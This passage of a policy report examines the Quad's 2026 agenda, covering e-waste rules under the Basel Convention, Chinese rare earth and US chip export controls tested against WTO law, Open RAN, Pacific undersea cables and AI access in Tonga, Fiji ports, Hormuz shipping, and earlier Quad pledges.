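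By early December 2026 the United States had not published a call for applications or named a recipient. The leaders did not mention recycling in their joint release of 17 November, as published by the Prime Minister of Australia, although *Quad's big critical minerals push* (Hilotin, 2026) reported that Trump had announced other minerals plans in Manila.

### How the Basel Convention affects shipments

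In a supply chain that runs from India through Malaysia to Japan, electronic waste cannot cross borders as freely as other goods. The main rules are in the Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty on hazardous and other wastes. Since 1 January 2025, they have covered all electronic waste, including non-hazardous waste.

An exporter must describe the shipment and show a contract with a recycler that can handle it safely. Its government then notifies the importing country and any country the shipment will pass through. The goods can leave only after the importing country agrees in writing, and the convention sets no deadline for its answer. Documents travel with the shipment, and the recycler later confirms that it has processed the waste.

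The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. This complicates waste trade within the Quad, because members of the convention may not trade the wastes it covers with a non-member unless they have a separate agreement with comparable protection. The United States can trade many recyclable wastes with Japan and Australia under the rules of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Neither India nor any ASEAN country belongs to the OECD.

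The convention's rules for a material also depend on how far a recycler has processed it. The table covers only the convention, and a country's own laws may be stricter.

| Shipment to an Indian recycler | Likely treatment under the convention |
|---|---|
| Whole hard drives from Japan | India must consent first |
| Whole hard drives from the US | Not allowed without a separate agreement |
| Clean, solid pieces of magnet alloy | May count as ordinary scrap metal, which needs no consent |
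| Magnet powder mixed with other waste | May need consent, depending on its contents |
| Refined rare earth oxide | A product, so the waste rules do not apply |

These rules favour removing magnets close to where people throw electronics away. The Quad governments cannot waive consent, because they promised in their May framework to respect their "international obligations", but they could process the paperwork electronically and approve reliable recyclers in advance. The convention also allows one consent to cover repeated shipments of the same waste for up to a year.

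American export controls may be another obstacle. Washington wants scrap to move more easily across borders, but it also controls exports of some valuable scrap, as the licence Quinn described shows. Countries that fear shortages have a reason to keep their waste at home.

### The objection to sending waste to poorer countries

Environmental groups fear that easier trade in scrap will move pollution from rich countries to poor ones. In 2007 Huo and colleagues published blood test results for 165 young children in Guiyu, a Chinese town where families took apart imported electronics at home. About 82% had blood lead levels above the safety threshold of the time. Lead can permanently damage a child's brain. Informal recyclers elsewhere still burn cables to reach the copper and use open acid baths to extract gold.

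The trade also continues despite the rules. In October 2025 the Basel Action Network, an American campaign group, reported that ten US companies had shipped more than 10,000 containers of suspected electronic waste abroad in about two years, much of it to Southeast Asia. Malaysia banned all imports of electronic waste in February 2026, so the Quad would struggle to send whole devices there for recycling, even if its four members agreed on faster paperwork among themselves.

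Supporters of the recycling plan can fairly answer that India and Southeast Asia themselves produce about eight million tonnes of electronic waste a year. New plants could run on local waste and take over work that people now do dangerously in back yards. But neither Jha's account nor the May framework restricts the plants to local waste. American officials could add that condition to the grants.

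Clean plants also have to compete for old computers with informal dealers, who can pay households more because they spend nothing on filters or protective equipment. If officials ban informal work, collectors may lose their income or hide what they do. A more promising approach is to pay collectors for whole devices and leave the dangerous steps to licensed plants. Researchers and aid agencies have proposed this for years, and an Indian company tried it in Bangalore in the 2000s.

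For imported waste, campaigners want independent inspection of recyclers and public records of where each shipment ends up. Under the convention, the exporting country must already take waste back if the recycler cannot process it as agreed and no other safe solution exists. The residue from successful recycling is harder to deal with. A tonne of drives yields less than eight kilograms of rare earth oxide, and a recycler that sells the oxide to Japan still has to dispose of used chemicals and contaminated dust in India. The donors could require each plant to set aside money for that disposal before it opens and to pay for regular blood tests for its workers and nearby children.

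## The complaint about arbitrary export restrictions

Recycling will take years to loosen China's hold on rare earths. In Atlanta, the Quad ministers also complained about governments that exploit such a hold, expressing "grave concerns regarding economic coercion, including through arbitrary export restrictions", according to IANS. They also criticized "non-market policies and practices that result in overcapacity" and disrupt supply chains in critical industries.

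An industry has overcapacity when its factories can make more than customers will buy at a price that covers the cost. A government can keep the surplus factories open with subsidies and cheap loans, and their owners then sell the extra output abroad. The United States and the European Union have often accused Chinese makers of steel, solar panels and electric cars of this, according to *Quad calls out export curbs, Strait of Hormuz closure*.

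The ministers seem to object to both excessive exports and export restrictions. The two complaints are connected, because cheap exports can put foreign competitors out of business, leaving customers without another supplier if the exports stop. Molycorp, which owned the only rare earth mine in the United States, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 after a long fall in prices.

### How the wording changed

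In July 2025 the Quad ministers said they were "deeply concerned" about the "abrupt constriction and future reliability of key supply chains", especially for critical minerals. They warned that relying on any one country for refining exposed their industries to economic coercion. They described coercion then as a risk of dependence, but by October 2026 they were treating it as something governments were already doing. By using the word "arbitrary", they also criticised a government's conduct, rather than describing only its speed as they had with "abrupt".

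But the later text is less specific. In 2025 the ministers mentioned minerals, products made from them and the technology for processing them. In Atlanta, IANS noted, they named no specific product or restriction. Their complaint is broad enough to cover China's draft controls on AI technology as well as its controls on minerals.

Between those two meetings, in New Delhi in May 2026, the ministers responded to the same worry mainly with their minerals framework. Jaishankar spoke mildly that day, describing the four countries as "market economies" that wanted stronger supply chains and more production capacity, according to *EAM's statement to the Press* (Indian Embassy in Kathmandu, 2026).

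The leaders repeated the complaint about export restrictions almost word for word in Manila on 17 November, according to the text on the Australian Prime Minister's website. They left out overcapacity, perhaps because this text was much shorter.

### Why readers took it to mean China

Shalal wrote for Reuters that the ministers "stopped short of calling out China", and mentioned their complaint alongside Japan's anger over Chinese mineral controls. Jacob noted that China dominates the processing of several minerals. China fits both parts of the complaint better than any other country because it is the largest refiner of rare earths and the main target of complaints about overcapacity.

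Rubio then removed most of the doubt about the target. He said that the behaviour came repeatedly from one country and that this would be "obvious to everybody", according to The Korea Times' *Quad not 'anti-China', says Rubio* (2026). Xin Qiang, an American studies scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Deng and Chu that the criticism was clearly directed at Beijing.

### How China's mineral licences work

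The US Geological Survey estimates that China mined about 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2024, or 69%. China's 91% share of refining gives it more power, because most ore from other countries has to be refined in Chinese plants.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep working at high temperatures in car motors and missiles. The rule applies to buyers in every country. A sale goes through these steps:

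1. The Chinese exporter applies to the commerce ministry and names its foreign customer.
2. The customer states in writing what it will use the material for.
3. Officials consider whether the material could end up in a weapon. They may ask for more evidence, such as technical details of the customer's product.
4. The ministry has 45 working days to decide.
5. If it approves, the exporter can ship the goods through customs.

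The 45 working days come to nine weeks, so a carmaker with four weeks' stock of magnets would run out five weeks before the deadline. From late 2025 the ministry also issued some general licences, which let an exporter supply an approved customer repeatedly for up to a year.

The restrictions quickly affected manufacturers. China's exports of rare earth magnets in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, although they recovered by August. In June Reuters reported that Maruti Suzuki, India's largest carmaker, had cut planned production of its first electric car for the six months to September from about 26,500 to 8,200. The shortage delayed most of these cars, but the company planned to catch up later in its financial year. Because Maruti's parent company is Japanese, the delay affected both India and Japan, two of the Quad's members.

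### The wider controls and the truce

In October 2025 Beijing went much further by announcing controls on five more rare earths, and on some foreign-made products that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese technology, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explained. The threshold was 0.1% of a product's value, so a German magnet that sold for $100 could have needed Chinese permission if it contained ten cents' worth of the listed materials. Officials would also have reviewed, case by case, sales for making the most advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses.

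That threshold never took effect. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and China suspended the October measures for a year. In return, Washington suspended a rule that extended its export bans to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 November 2026, with the pause about to end, Beijing extended it by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists the six notices covered by the extension, including some on batteries and superhard materials.

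Later that month, China extended a second pause, on a December 2024 rule that in principle bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States (王, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). Chipmakers use gallium and germanium. A separate ban on selling dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users stayed in place (Global Times, 2026, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*).

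| Chinese measure | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences of April 2025 | Seven rare earths and related magnets, for all foreign buyers | In force |
| Six notices of October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some battery and superhard materials, some foreign-made products | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Near-ban of December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
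| Military ban of December 2024 | Dual-use goods for American military users | In force |
| Measures of early 2026 against Japan | Dual-use goods that could strengthen Japan's armed forces | Outside both suspensions |

A manufacturer that needs dysprosium gains little from the truce, because its supplier still has to apply for a licence. The short extensions also make planning difficult. Foreign companies cannot open a rare earth refinery in two months, so they remain dependent on China while both pauses last.

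### The measures against Japan

Japan has faced this problem for longer. In September 2010 it detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near islands that Japan and China both claim. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan then stopped for about two months, although Beijing denied ordering a ban.

The latest dispute began in November 2025, when Prime Minister Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which would legally allow Japan to use force. China demanded that she withdraw the remark. In January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and to anyone else whose purchases would strengthen Japan's military. It also warned companies in other countries not to pass such goods on. In February it barred exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese companies and institutions, including parts of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries,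 and put 20 more on a watch list for stricter checks.

These measures fit the usual meaning of economic coercion better than the general licences do, because Beijing restricted trade when a government refused its request to take back a political statement.

### What makes a restriction arbitrary

The ministers did not define "arbitrary". In ordinary speech, officials act arbitrarily if they have no good reason for a decision or follow no consistent rule. The 2010 stoppage is a clear example because China published no rule. The April 2025 licences are harder to judge because China published the list of materials and the procedure, but a buyer in India cannot predict whether or when officials will approve its order.

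A restriction can also be coercive without being arbitrary. A government could announce that it will not sell magnets to any country that receives Taiwan's president, and then apply the rule consistently. The rule would be clear to everyone but would still put pressure on the countries affected.

Trade law offers a more exact test. China and all four Quad countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose main agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). A lawyer would check an export restriction in this order:

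1. **Does it limit exports?** Article XI prohibits bans, quotas and other limits on exports, apart from duties and taxes. WTO panels have treated a licence as a limit if officials are free to refuse it.
2. **Is there a shortage at home?** A government may restrict exports temporarily to relieve a critical shortage of food or another essential product.
3. **Does it conserve a resource?** Article XX allows limits that help conserve an exhaustible resource, but only if the government also restricts production or consumption at home. It must avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in the same position, which is the closest the GATT comes to the ministers' phrase.
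4. **Does it protect national security?** Article XXI allows a government to take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, in certain situations. They include trade that supplies armed forces, and a war "or other emergency in international relations".

The dispute that ended in 2014 depended on the third question. The United States, the European Union and Japan had complained in 2012 about China's export quotas and duties on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China answered that it was conserving scarce minerals and limiting pollution from the mines. The judges accepted that a country may conserve its minerals, but found that the quotas were designed to help Chinese industry. Chinese factories could buy material that the quotas kept from foreign ones. China scrapped the quotas in January 2015 and the duties that May.

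### Applying the test to the licences of April 2025

China's licences for the seven rare earths almost certainly fail the first question, because the ministry can refuse them. As the world's largest producer, China would struggle to justify them by citing a shortage. Conservation would also be a weak justification, since Chinese carmakers can buy the same magnets at home without an export licence. Beijing does limit how much its companies may mine, but it justified the licences on national security grounds.

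The outcome therefore depends on Article XXI. China has a good case for refusing dysprosium to a missile manufacturer, but a much weaker one for holding up magnets for Maruti's cars, unless it can show that somebody was likely to divert them. It might argue that its conflict with Washington is an emergency in international relations. A WTO panel rejected a similar argument from the United States in December 2022, in a case about labels on goods from Hong Kong, because it did not consider US–China relations over Hong Kong bad enough to count as one. Relations have worsened since then, but an emergency with Washington would not obviously justify delaying shipments to India.

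The timing also weakens Beijing's claim that the controls protect its security. Beijing announced the licence requirements two days after a tariff increase, and later suspended related controls in exchange for American concessions. Lower tariffs would not reduce any danger to China from dysprosium reaching the wrong buyer.

China's ban on supplying Japan's armed forces is its most openly political measure, but it may also have the best legal defence, because it is close to the situation that Article XXI describes. The GATT test depends mainly on what a restriction covers and how the government can justify it, and was not designed to catch every use of trade as pressure.

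A final ruling is unlikely because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses before a panel can stop the case by appealing, since the body has no members to hear the appeal.

### The same test for American chips

The best objection to the Quad's complaint is that the United States, its most powerful member, also restricts exports. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and at first it intended to refuse most applications. Chen Hong, who studies international relations at East China Normal University, complained to Deng and Chu that Washington describes its own controls as protecting national security and China's as coercion.

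The US Commerce Department issued its licence rule for chips going to four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil on 16 November 2026, the day before the Quad leaders expressed their concern about arbitrary export restrictions. The timing gave the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, an easy reply. He called the American rule "typical economic coercion" on the same day as the Quad statement, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

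Under the GATT test, the American controls look much like the Chinese ones. They limit exports, and the United States, like China, justifies them on security grounds; it does not claim a shortage or a need for conservation. The same Nvidia chip can help design a weapon or answer a nurse's question in Jakarta, so Washington's case for restricting sales is strong for a Chinese military laboratory but weaker for an ordinary cloud company. China began a WTO dispute over the controls in December 2022, but it has not led to a ruling.

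American officials have also used their controls to bargain. In July 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal on rare earth magnets. That December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25% of the sales. If the chip was too dangerous to sell, that payment did not make it safer. Nvidia has since stopped those shipments, according to an AFP reporter's question in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 18, 2026* (2026).

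Tariffs are an even more awkward subject within the Quad, because one member has used them against another in a way that meets the ordinary definition of economic coercion. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50%, half of it as a penalty for India's purchases of Russian oil. It dropped the penalty in February 2026, saying that India had agreed to stop buying it.

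The other members have restricted exports too. In 2019 Japan tightened licensing for exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over compensation for wartime labour. In June 2025, according to Reuters, India asked its state-owned rare earth company to suspend exports to Japan so that Indian manufacturers would have enough.

### Washington's reply

American officials defend the chip controls by pointing to their purpose. The November rule's stated aim is to keep sensitive technology from restricted countries and organisations. The department cited a high risk that companies in the five countries would pass chips on to China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the general idea "a small yard and a high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and normal trade in the rest.

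Denying a rival something dangerous is different from withholding a product until the rival gives way. A government that only wants to keep chips out of Chinese weapons has no reason to make a demand or offer a deal. China's measures against Japan came with a demand. Its rare earth licences also affect many more bystanders than chip controls do, because a car factory in any country may need the magnets.

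Washington weakened this defence when it put the H20 into a trade deal and asked for a share of H200 sales. The chip rule has also expanded to cover four Southeast Asian countries that the Quad wants to help with AI. The defence still works for controls that officials apply consistently and refuse to trade away.

Its legal argument is less useful. The United States has long maintained that only a country can judge what its own security requires, and that WTO panels may not review that judgment. WTO panels have rejected this view since 2019. If they accepted it, China could use it to defend all its mineral controls.

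### How Beijing responded to the Quad

The Chinese embassy in Washington gave a restrained response to the Atlanta release. The Korea Times reported that embassy spokesman Liu Chang said China opposed "exclusive groupings" and that cooperation between countries should not target anyone else. He did not discuss the mineral controls.

State media went further in a Global Times editorial, which appeared in People's Daily Online's *'The Quad is not an anti-China coalition'* (2026). The editorial told readers to judge the Quad by its actions and argued that a group excluding Chinese industries in the name of supply chain security would be a tool for containing China, whatever Rubio called it. Xin attributed the complaint about overcapacity to anxiety over Chinese competition.

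Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, asked Deng and Chu who had disrupted the supply chains in the first place. The dates give him some support. China announced its near-ban on gallium and germanium one day after the United States tightened its chip controls in December 2024. It introduced the April 2025 licences two days after Trump's tariffs, and the October controls ten days after the American rule on subsidiaries.

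Retaliation explains why China acted against the United States, but not why Indian carmakers had to wait for magnets, since India had imposed none of the measures China was retaliating against. The restrictions on Japan followed a remark about Taiwan, and the 2010 interruption came twelve years before the American chip controls.

### Why the four left China out

Each of the four governments had its own reasons to be careful.

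Trump planned to travel from the Quad summit to Shenzhen for his third meeting of the year with Xi, and the truce on minerals was due to expire on 10 November, a week before the summit. Beijing and Washington had good reason to avoid a quarrel before they extended it. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) described the extension as a formal step ahead of that meeting. Edgard Kagan, a former US ambassador to Malaysia, told The Korea Times that the Quad summit was less a signal to China than a way to strengthen Washington's negotiating position before the meeting. A vague complaint suited that purpose because it showed that other countries supported Washington without making Xi answer an accusation.

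India has avoided formal alliances since independence, a policy its diplomats once called non-alignment and now usually call strategic autonomy. It shares a disputed border with China and has been repairing relations since the two countries agreed on patrols there in October 2024. Indian companies buy critical minerals from China, and Chinese shipments of speciality fertiliser to India ran late in 2025. When Wang Yi visited New Delhi that August, he reportedly promised to help with supplies of both. An Indian minister who hopes for more such promises has little to gain from signing a public accusation.

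Australia has experienced economic coercion itself. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and lobster, and lifted the last major restrictions only at the end of 2024. China still buys about a third of Australia's exports. Chen argued that Canberra had little reason to risk a recovery it had worked hard for, and his reading is plausible on this point.

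Japan had the best reason to name China and the most to gain from the other members' support. It probably preferred a vague sentence that all four countries would sign to a blunt one that it would have to sign alone. Japan also still buys more than half of its rare earths from China, so its manufacturers depend on the officials the ministers were criticising.

The drawback of the compromise is that the ministers in Atlanta made no specific request that China could accept or refuse. When the United States and Japan went to the WTO in 2012, they listed the minerals at issue and the quotas and duties they wanted China to remove, and China removed them within nine months of the final ruling.

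## Telecoms networks, undersea cables, ports and sea lanes

Much of the rest of the Atlanta release concerns the movement of data, goods and fuel, and it includes three named harbours in Fiji. The ministers also complained about export restrictions, without naming a country. Mobile networks and undersea cables directly affect access to AI. A nurse in Tonga, for example, needs both to reach an AI service abroad. Digital identity and fuel supplies affect access less directly. The plans for scam centres, ports and shipping lanes are mostly unrelated to the AI pledge, apart from appearing in the same document.

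### Choosing countries for 5G, 6G and Open RAN

Jha reported that the four governments plan to pick priority countries for work on 5G, 6G, Open RAN and AI-enabled radio networks. They also want a pipeline of trusted 5G projects, which usually means a list of proposals ready for a lender or donor to consider. They have not named the countries or said how they will choose them. The best candidates are probably countries whose operators are about to replace old equipment, since an operator that has just bought a Huawei network will not want another for years.

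In May the Quad announced a project on telecoms standards that would focus mainly on 6G, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Factsheet* (2026). The industry expects to finish the first 6G standards near the end of the decade, so cooperation on 6G now means influencing those standards. Companies whose inventions become part of a standard can collect patent fees from everyone who uses it.

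The United States is also working on 6G with a larger group of countries. The US Commerce Department's telecoms agency had gathered 24 nations by August (Lee, *US rallies 24 nations to compete for 6G*, 2026), and India joined in September (Free Press Journal, *India Joins US & 24 Nations In Global 6G Initiative*, 2026). Pacific islands that still rely on 4G will gain little from this work before the 2030s.

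### How Open RAN divides a base station

The radio access network, or RAN, is the part of a mobile network, mainly base stations, that connects phones to the operator's central computers. Operators have traditionally bought each base station from a single company, whose parts did not work properly with a competitor's. Open RAN uses published standards for the connections between three parts of the base station, so that different companies can make them.

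| Part | Usual location | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Radio unit | On the mast | Turns data into radio signals and back |
| Distributed unit | At the mast or within about 20 km | Corrects errors and decides, many times a second, which phone may transmit |
| Central unit | In a data centre, serving many masts | Encrypts traffic and keeps calls going as phones move between masts |

For example, an operator could buy radios from the Japanese company Fujitsu and run software from the American company Mavenir on ordinary servers. If Fujitsu raised its prices, the operator could replace the radios and keep the software and servers.

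Open RAN also allows for a controller that runs other developers' software, including AI programs that can learn when demand falls and turn off some of the equipment. If a mast's radios draw three kilowatts and a program turns off a third of them for six hours a night, it saves about 2,200 kilowatt-hours a year, which is useful where masts run on diesel.

Most "AI-enabled" networks use AI to manage themselves, which does not give anyone access to an AI service. Some companies want to go further and put AI chips at or near base stations. The chips would process radio signals and use their spare capacity to run AI applications for people nearby. Nvidia helped found an industry group for this in February 2024. A clinic might then get answers from a small model at a local base station, but starting on a thinly populated island would be expensive.

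### Why the supplier matters

The company that makes a base station updates its software for years, and its engineers often have remote access to repair faults. Someone who misused that access could track phones or shut down masts in a crisis. Encrypted apps would protect message content but not keep the network running. American and Australian officials worry that Beijing could order Huawei or ZTE to help it, because a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to support state intelligence work. Huawei says it has never spied for Beijing and would refuse to.

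The Quad governments also have a commercial interest. Five companies, none from a Quad country, earn about 95% of the world's RAN revenue: Huawei and ZTE of China, Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. American, Japanese and Indian companies that make only some of the parts have a better chance of selling them if operators can mix suppliers. In May the ministers said open designs could "reduce reliance on single-vendor systems", according to NE Global's *Australia, India, Japan, and U.S. address Indo-Pacific challenges*.

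An open network can still be insecure, because an operator with more suppliers has more software to check and more connections to protect. A 2023 report for the Quad concluded that Open RAN did not fundamentally change the security risks of a mobile network. Open RAN also does not exclude Chinese companies, which can build to the same standards. Its main security benefit is that an operator can replace a supplier it no longer trusts without replacing everything.

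Many operators do not use the freedom Open RAN gives them to mix suppliers. When the American operator AT&T announced a move to Open RAN in 2023, it gave Ericsson a contract worth up to $14 billion for most of the work. A small operator with a dozen engineers has even more reason to want one company to call when the network fails. The Quad's Open RAN trial is in Palau, which chose its suppliers in February 2026.

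### What a cable means for AI in Tonga

Most Pacific traffic to foreign data centres travels by undersea cable. Tonga, a country of about 100,000 people, has an 827-kilometre cable to Suva in Fiji, where its traffic joins larger cables to Australia and the United States.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so every 100 kilometres of cable adds one millisecond to a round trip. The table gives the shortest possible delay on approximate routes from Tonga's capital, Nuku'alofa. Equipment along the way makes real delays longer. The last column applies these delays to an AI agent that updates records on a hospital's computer while the agent's model runs abroad. The agent takes 40 steps and must wait for a reply after each one.

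| Route | One round trip | Network delay over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cable to Sydney, 4,300 km | 43 milliseconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Cable to California, 10,300 km | 103 milliseconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,800 km up | 480 milliseconds | 19 seconds |

A nurse typing a question to a model over a cable connection would hardly notice the network delay, because the model often takes several seconds to answer. If she spoke to the model over a geostationary satellite link, she would notice the delay, because a half-second pause makes people talk over each other.

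Capacity matters more. On 15 January 2022 a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable, and a ship finished repairing it on 22 February. In the first days, phone companies restored a patchy satellite service with about a tenth of normal capacity. With a tenth of its usual capacity, a hospital that normally gets 50 megabits a second would have five.

| Task | Data to move | By cable | During the outage |
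|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question in text | 0.1 megabytes | Under 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Send a chest X-ray | 20 megabytes | 3 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Send a CT scan | 500 megabytes | 80 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Download a small open-weight model | 20 gigabytes | 53 minutes | 9 hours |

The hospital could still send questions as text, but it would struggle to send many scans to an AI service in Sydney. If it had downloaded the small model before the eruption, staff could have run the model on the hospital's own computer throughout, provided the power stayed on. Low-orbit satellites such as Starlink's now have delays much closer to a cable's. They are a good backup, but all the users in an area share their capacity.

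### New cable routes

According to Jha, the four countries are advancing trusted, high-speed cable routes with alternative connections and sharing advice on network security. Press accounts of the release give no route, cost or completion date. The Quad had already promised to help connect every Pacific Islands Forum member by cable by the end of 2026.

Alternative connections would help Tonga most. If one cable is out of service 1% of the time, users lose about three and a half days of service a year. With two such cables that fail independently, they lose both for less than an hour a year. But a single event can break more than one cable, as the 2022 eruption did when it cut both Tonga's international cable and the one between its own islands. A second cable therefore has to take a different path along the seabed, and preferably come ashore somewhere else.

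Such a cable is expensive for a small country. Tonga's, which opened in 2013, cost a little over $30 million. At the same price per kilometre, the Quad's entire $85 million AI pledge would pay for little more than 2,000 kilometres of cable, about half the distance from Tonga to Sydney.

Four companies build most long-distance undersea cables: SubCom of the United States, NEC of Japan, Alcatel Submarine Networks of France and HMN Tech of China. The ministers presumably use "trusted" to mean that HMN should not get the work. A supplier or the operator of a landing station could try to copy traffic or cut it off. Encryption protects most of the content, but the danger of losing service is harder to remove.

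### Digital identity

The governments will continue to map their standards for digital identity, aiming to produce what the May fact sheet described as a technical "translation guide". Australia, for instance, grades identity checks from IP1 to IP4, while US guidelines use three levels. An American bank could use the guide to find which Australian grade meets its requirements.

The four governments and their companies would benefit first. A poorer country could later use the guide to design its own identity system, which, if reliable, would help a clinic's AI tool open the right patient's record. But the clinic can use AI without such a system, and no Quad government has promised to build one there.

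### Scam centres

The scam operations that the ministers promised to dismantle are based largely in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. Criminals there run guarded compounds where workers cheat people online, often through false romances or investments. Many of the workers are victims too. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited credible estimates that gangs were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to take part. The Quad ministers had already expressed concern in May about Myanmar's conflict and the spread of transnational crime, in the Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting Joint Statement*.

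The Quad's members can freeze money, impose sanctions and press host governments, but the Quad has no police force and cannot raid a compound in Cambodia. In October 2025 the United States announced that it had seized about $15 billion in bitcoin in a case against Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian business group, whom it accused of running scam compounds with forced labour. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China, so he did not come before an American court despite the strong American case against him.

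This work does little for AI access. Scammers themselves use AI to translate messages and imitate faces, so cheaper AI could make policing harder.

### The ports in Fiji

The Quad governments are working with Fiji to modernise ports at Suva, Lautoka and Rokobili. The project grew out of a Quad ports conference in India in October 2025, and the governments announced it in New Delhi in May 2026. They want more trade and port capacity along the region's main shipping routes, according to the May fact sheet from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

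Jha reported only two national tasks in Fiji: the American planning framework and Australia's study of a new transshipment port. He reported none for India or Japan.

At a transshipment port, workers move containers from large ships to smaller ones. A shipping line could bring goods for Tonga, Samoa and Tuvalu to Fiji in one vessel and send them on from there. That might lower freight costs if enough cargo passes through. If not, Fiji could be left with an expensive port that too few ships use.

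*Quad's proposed port project in Fiji risks being 'another empty promise'* (Siow, 2026) reported that analysts in June doubted the four governments' commitment to the project and saw an opening for China to expand its influence. Fiji could turn to China instead. Its prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, said in late 2023 that he hoped to work with China on ports and shipyards. In Atlanta, the ministers partly answered the doubts by naming the three sites and two of the agencies' tasks, but both tasks are still planning work, and the ministers announced no money for construction.

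Better ports would make it only slightly easier to import servers, because servers are light enough to send by air. The port project is a matter of trade policy and competition with China and has almost no connection to AI.

### How the Gulf war reached the Quad's agenda

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. By the time the Quad ministers met in New Delhi in May, the fighting had halted energy shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, Newsday reported. In 2024 about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait, roughly a fifth of world consumption, and more than four-fifths of the crude went to Asia. Japan buys over 90% of its crude from the Middle East. Australia buys most of its petrol and diesel from Asian refineries, many of which depend on Gulf crude.

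The ministers therefore had an urgent reason to add energy to their economic agenda. They said in the Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad Statement on Indo-Pacific Energy Security* (2026) that disruption to oil, gas and products such as fertiliser heavily affected the region. Iran also planned to charge ships for passing through the strait, and Wong said in New Delhi that the four opposed "any tolling proposition".

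The ministers said in Atlanta that freedom of navigation needed protection in the Strait of Hormuz, the Red Sea, and Bab el-Mandeb, the strait that joins the Red Sea to the Gulf of Aden. According to Jha, they appealed to international law as reflected in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, rather than asking every country to obey the convention itself. The distinction matters because the United States has never joined the convention, although it accepts most of the navigation rules as customary law. Iran signed the convention but did not ratify it, and has argued that only members can claim its full right of passage through straits. Under the convention, a coastal state may charge a ship for a service such as a pilot but not simply for passing through its waters.

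The wording also let the Quad avoid judging a war that one member was fighting. All four members could support open sea lanes, whatever they thought of the decision to attack Iran.

The other two waterways became dangerous earlier, when the Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking merchant ships there in late 2023. Many shipping lines sent their vessels around Africa instead. Jha reported that the ministers were concerned with ships there, but cables between Asia and Europe also run through the Red Sea, and they are the one real link between this part of the release and AI. When several of them broke near Jeddah in September 2025, Microsoft warned customers of its Azure cloud to expect delays on traffic through the Middle East.

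### The fuel forum of September 2026

At the first Quad Fuel Security Forum, the four countries discussed larger petroleum reserves and fuel stocks. Their stocks differ widely. The International Energy Agency requires members that are net importers of oil to hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. Japan had well over 200 days' worth before the war, while Australia had missed the target for more than a decade. In India, which is not a full member, the government's underground stores could hold about nine and a half days of imports, although oil companies keep much more.

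Jha described talks about the four countries' own fuel stocks, with no promise to share them. Tonga still generates most of its electricity from imported diesel, so a fuel shortage could shut down its phone masts and hospital computers even if its undersea cable still worked. A regional reserve that Pacific islands could draw on would do more for their access to AI than larger stocks in Australia or Japan, unless those governments agreed to release fuel to them.

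## What became of earlier Quad pledges

Five Quad projects are old enough to compare with what the governments first announced: Palau's mobile network, the Pacific cables, Covid vaccines, infrastructure fellowships and research on AI in farming. Most of the delivery figures come from the governments that made the promises, so evidence from journalists and recipients is especially useful.

### A billion vaccine doses from one factory

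The Quad's leaders made their largest promise at their first summit, held online on 12 March 2021. The Indian company Biological E would use American finance to make at least one billion doses of Covid vaccine by the end of 2022, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021). The vaccine needed approval from a strict national regulator or the World Health Organization. The governments named one candidate, Johnson & Johnson's.

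In September 2021 the four countries said they had separately pledged to donate more than 1.2 billion doses worldwide, according to the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia* (2021), which gives no deadline. By the end of 2022 they had delivered almost 800 million, about two-thirds of the total, including more than 400 million to the Indo-Pacific, according to the leaders' summit text, PM Transcripts' *The Wilmington declaration* (2024). The declaration gives no number for Biological E.

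Production in India slipped for several reasons. A devastating wave of infections began within weeks of the first summit, and India held back vaccine exports until October 2021. It had a strong case for doing so. India had fully vaccinated less than 15% of its own people when nearly six billion doses had been given worldwide, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The Quad’s push for global vaccine equity*.

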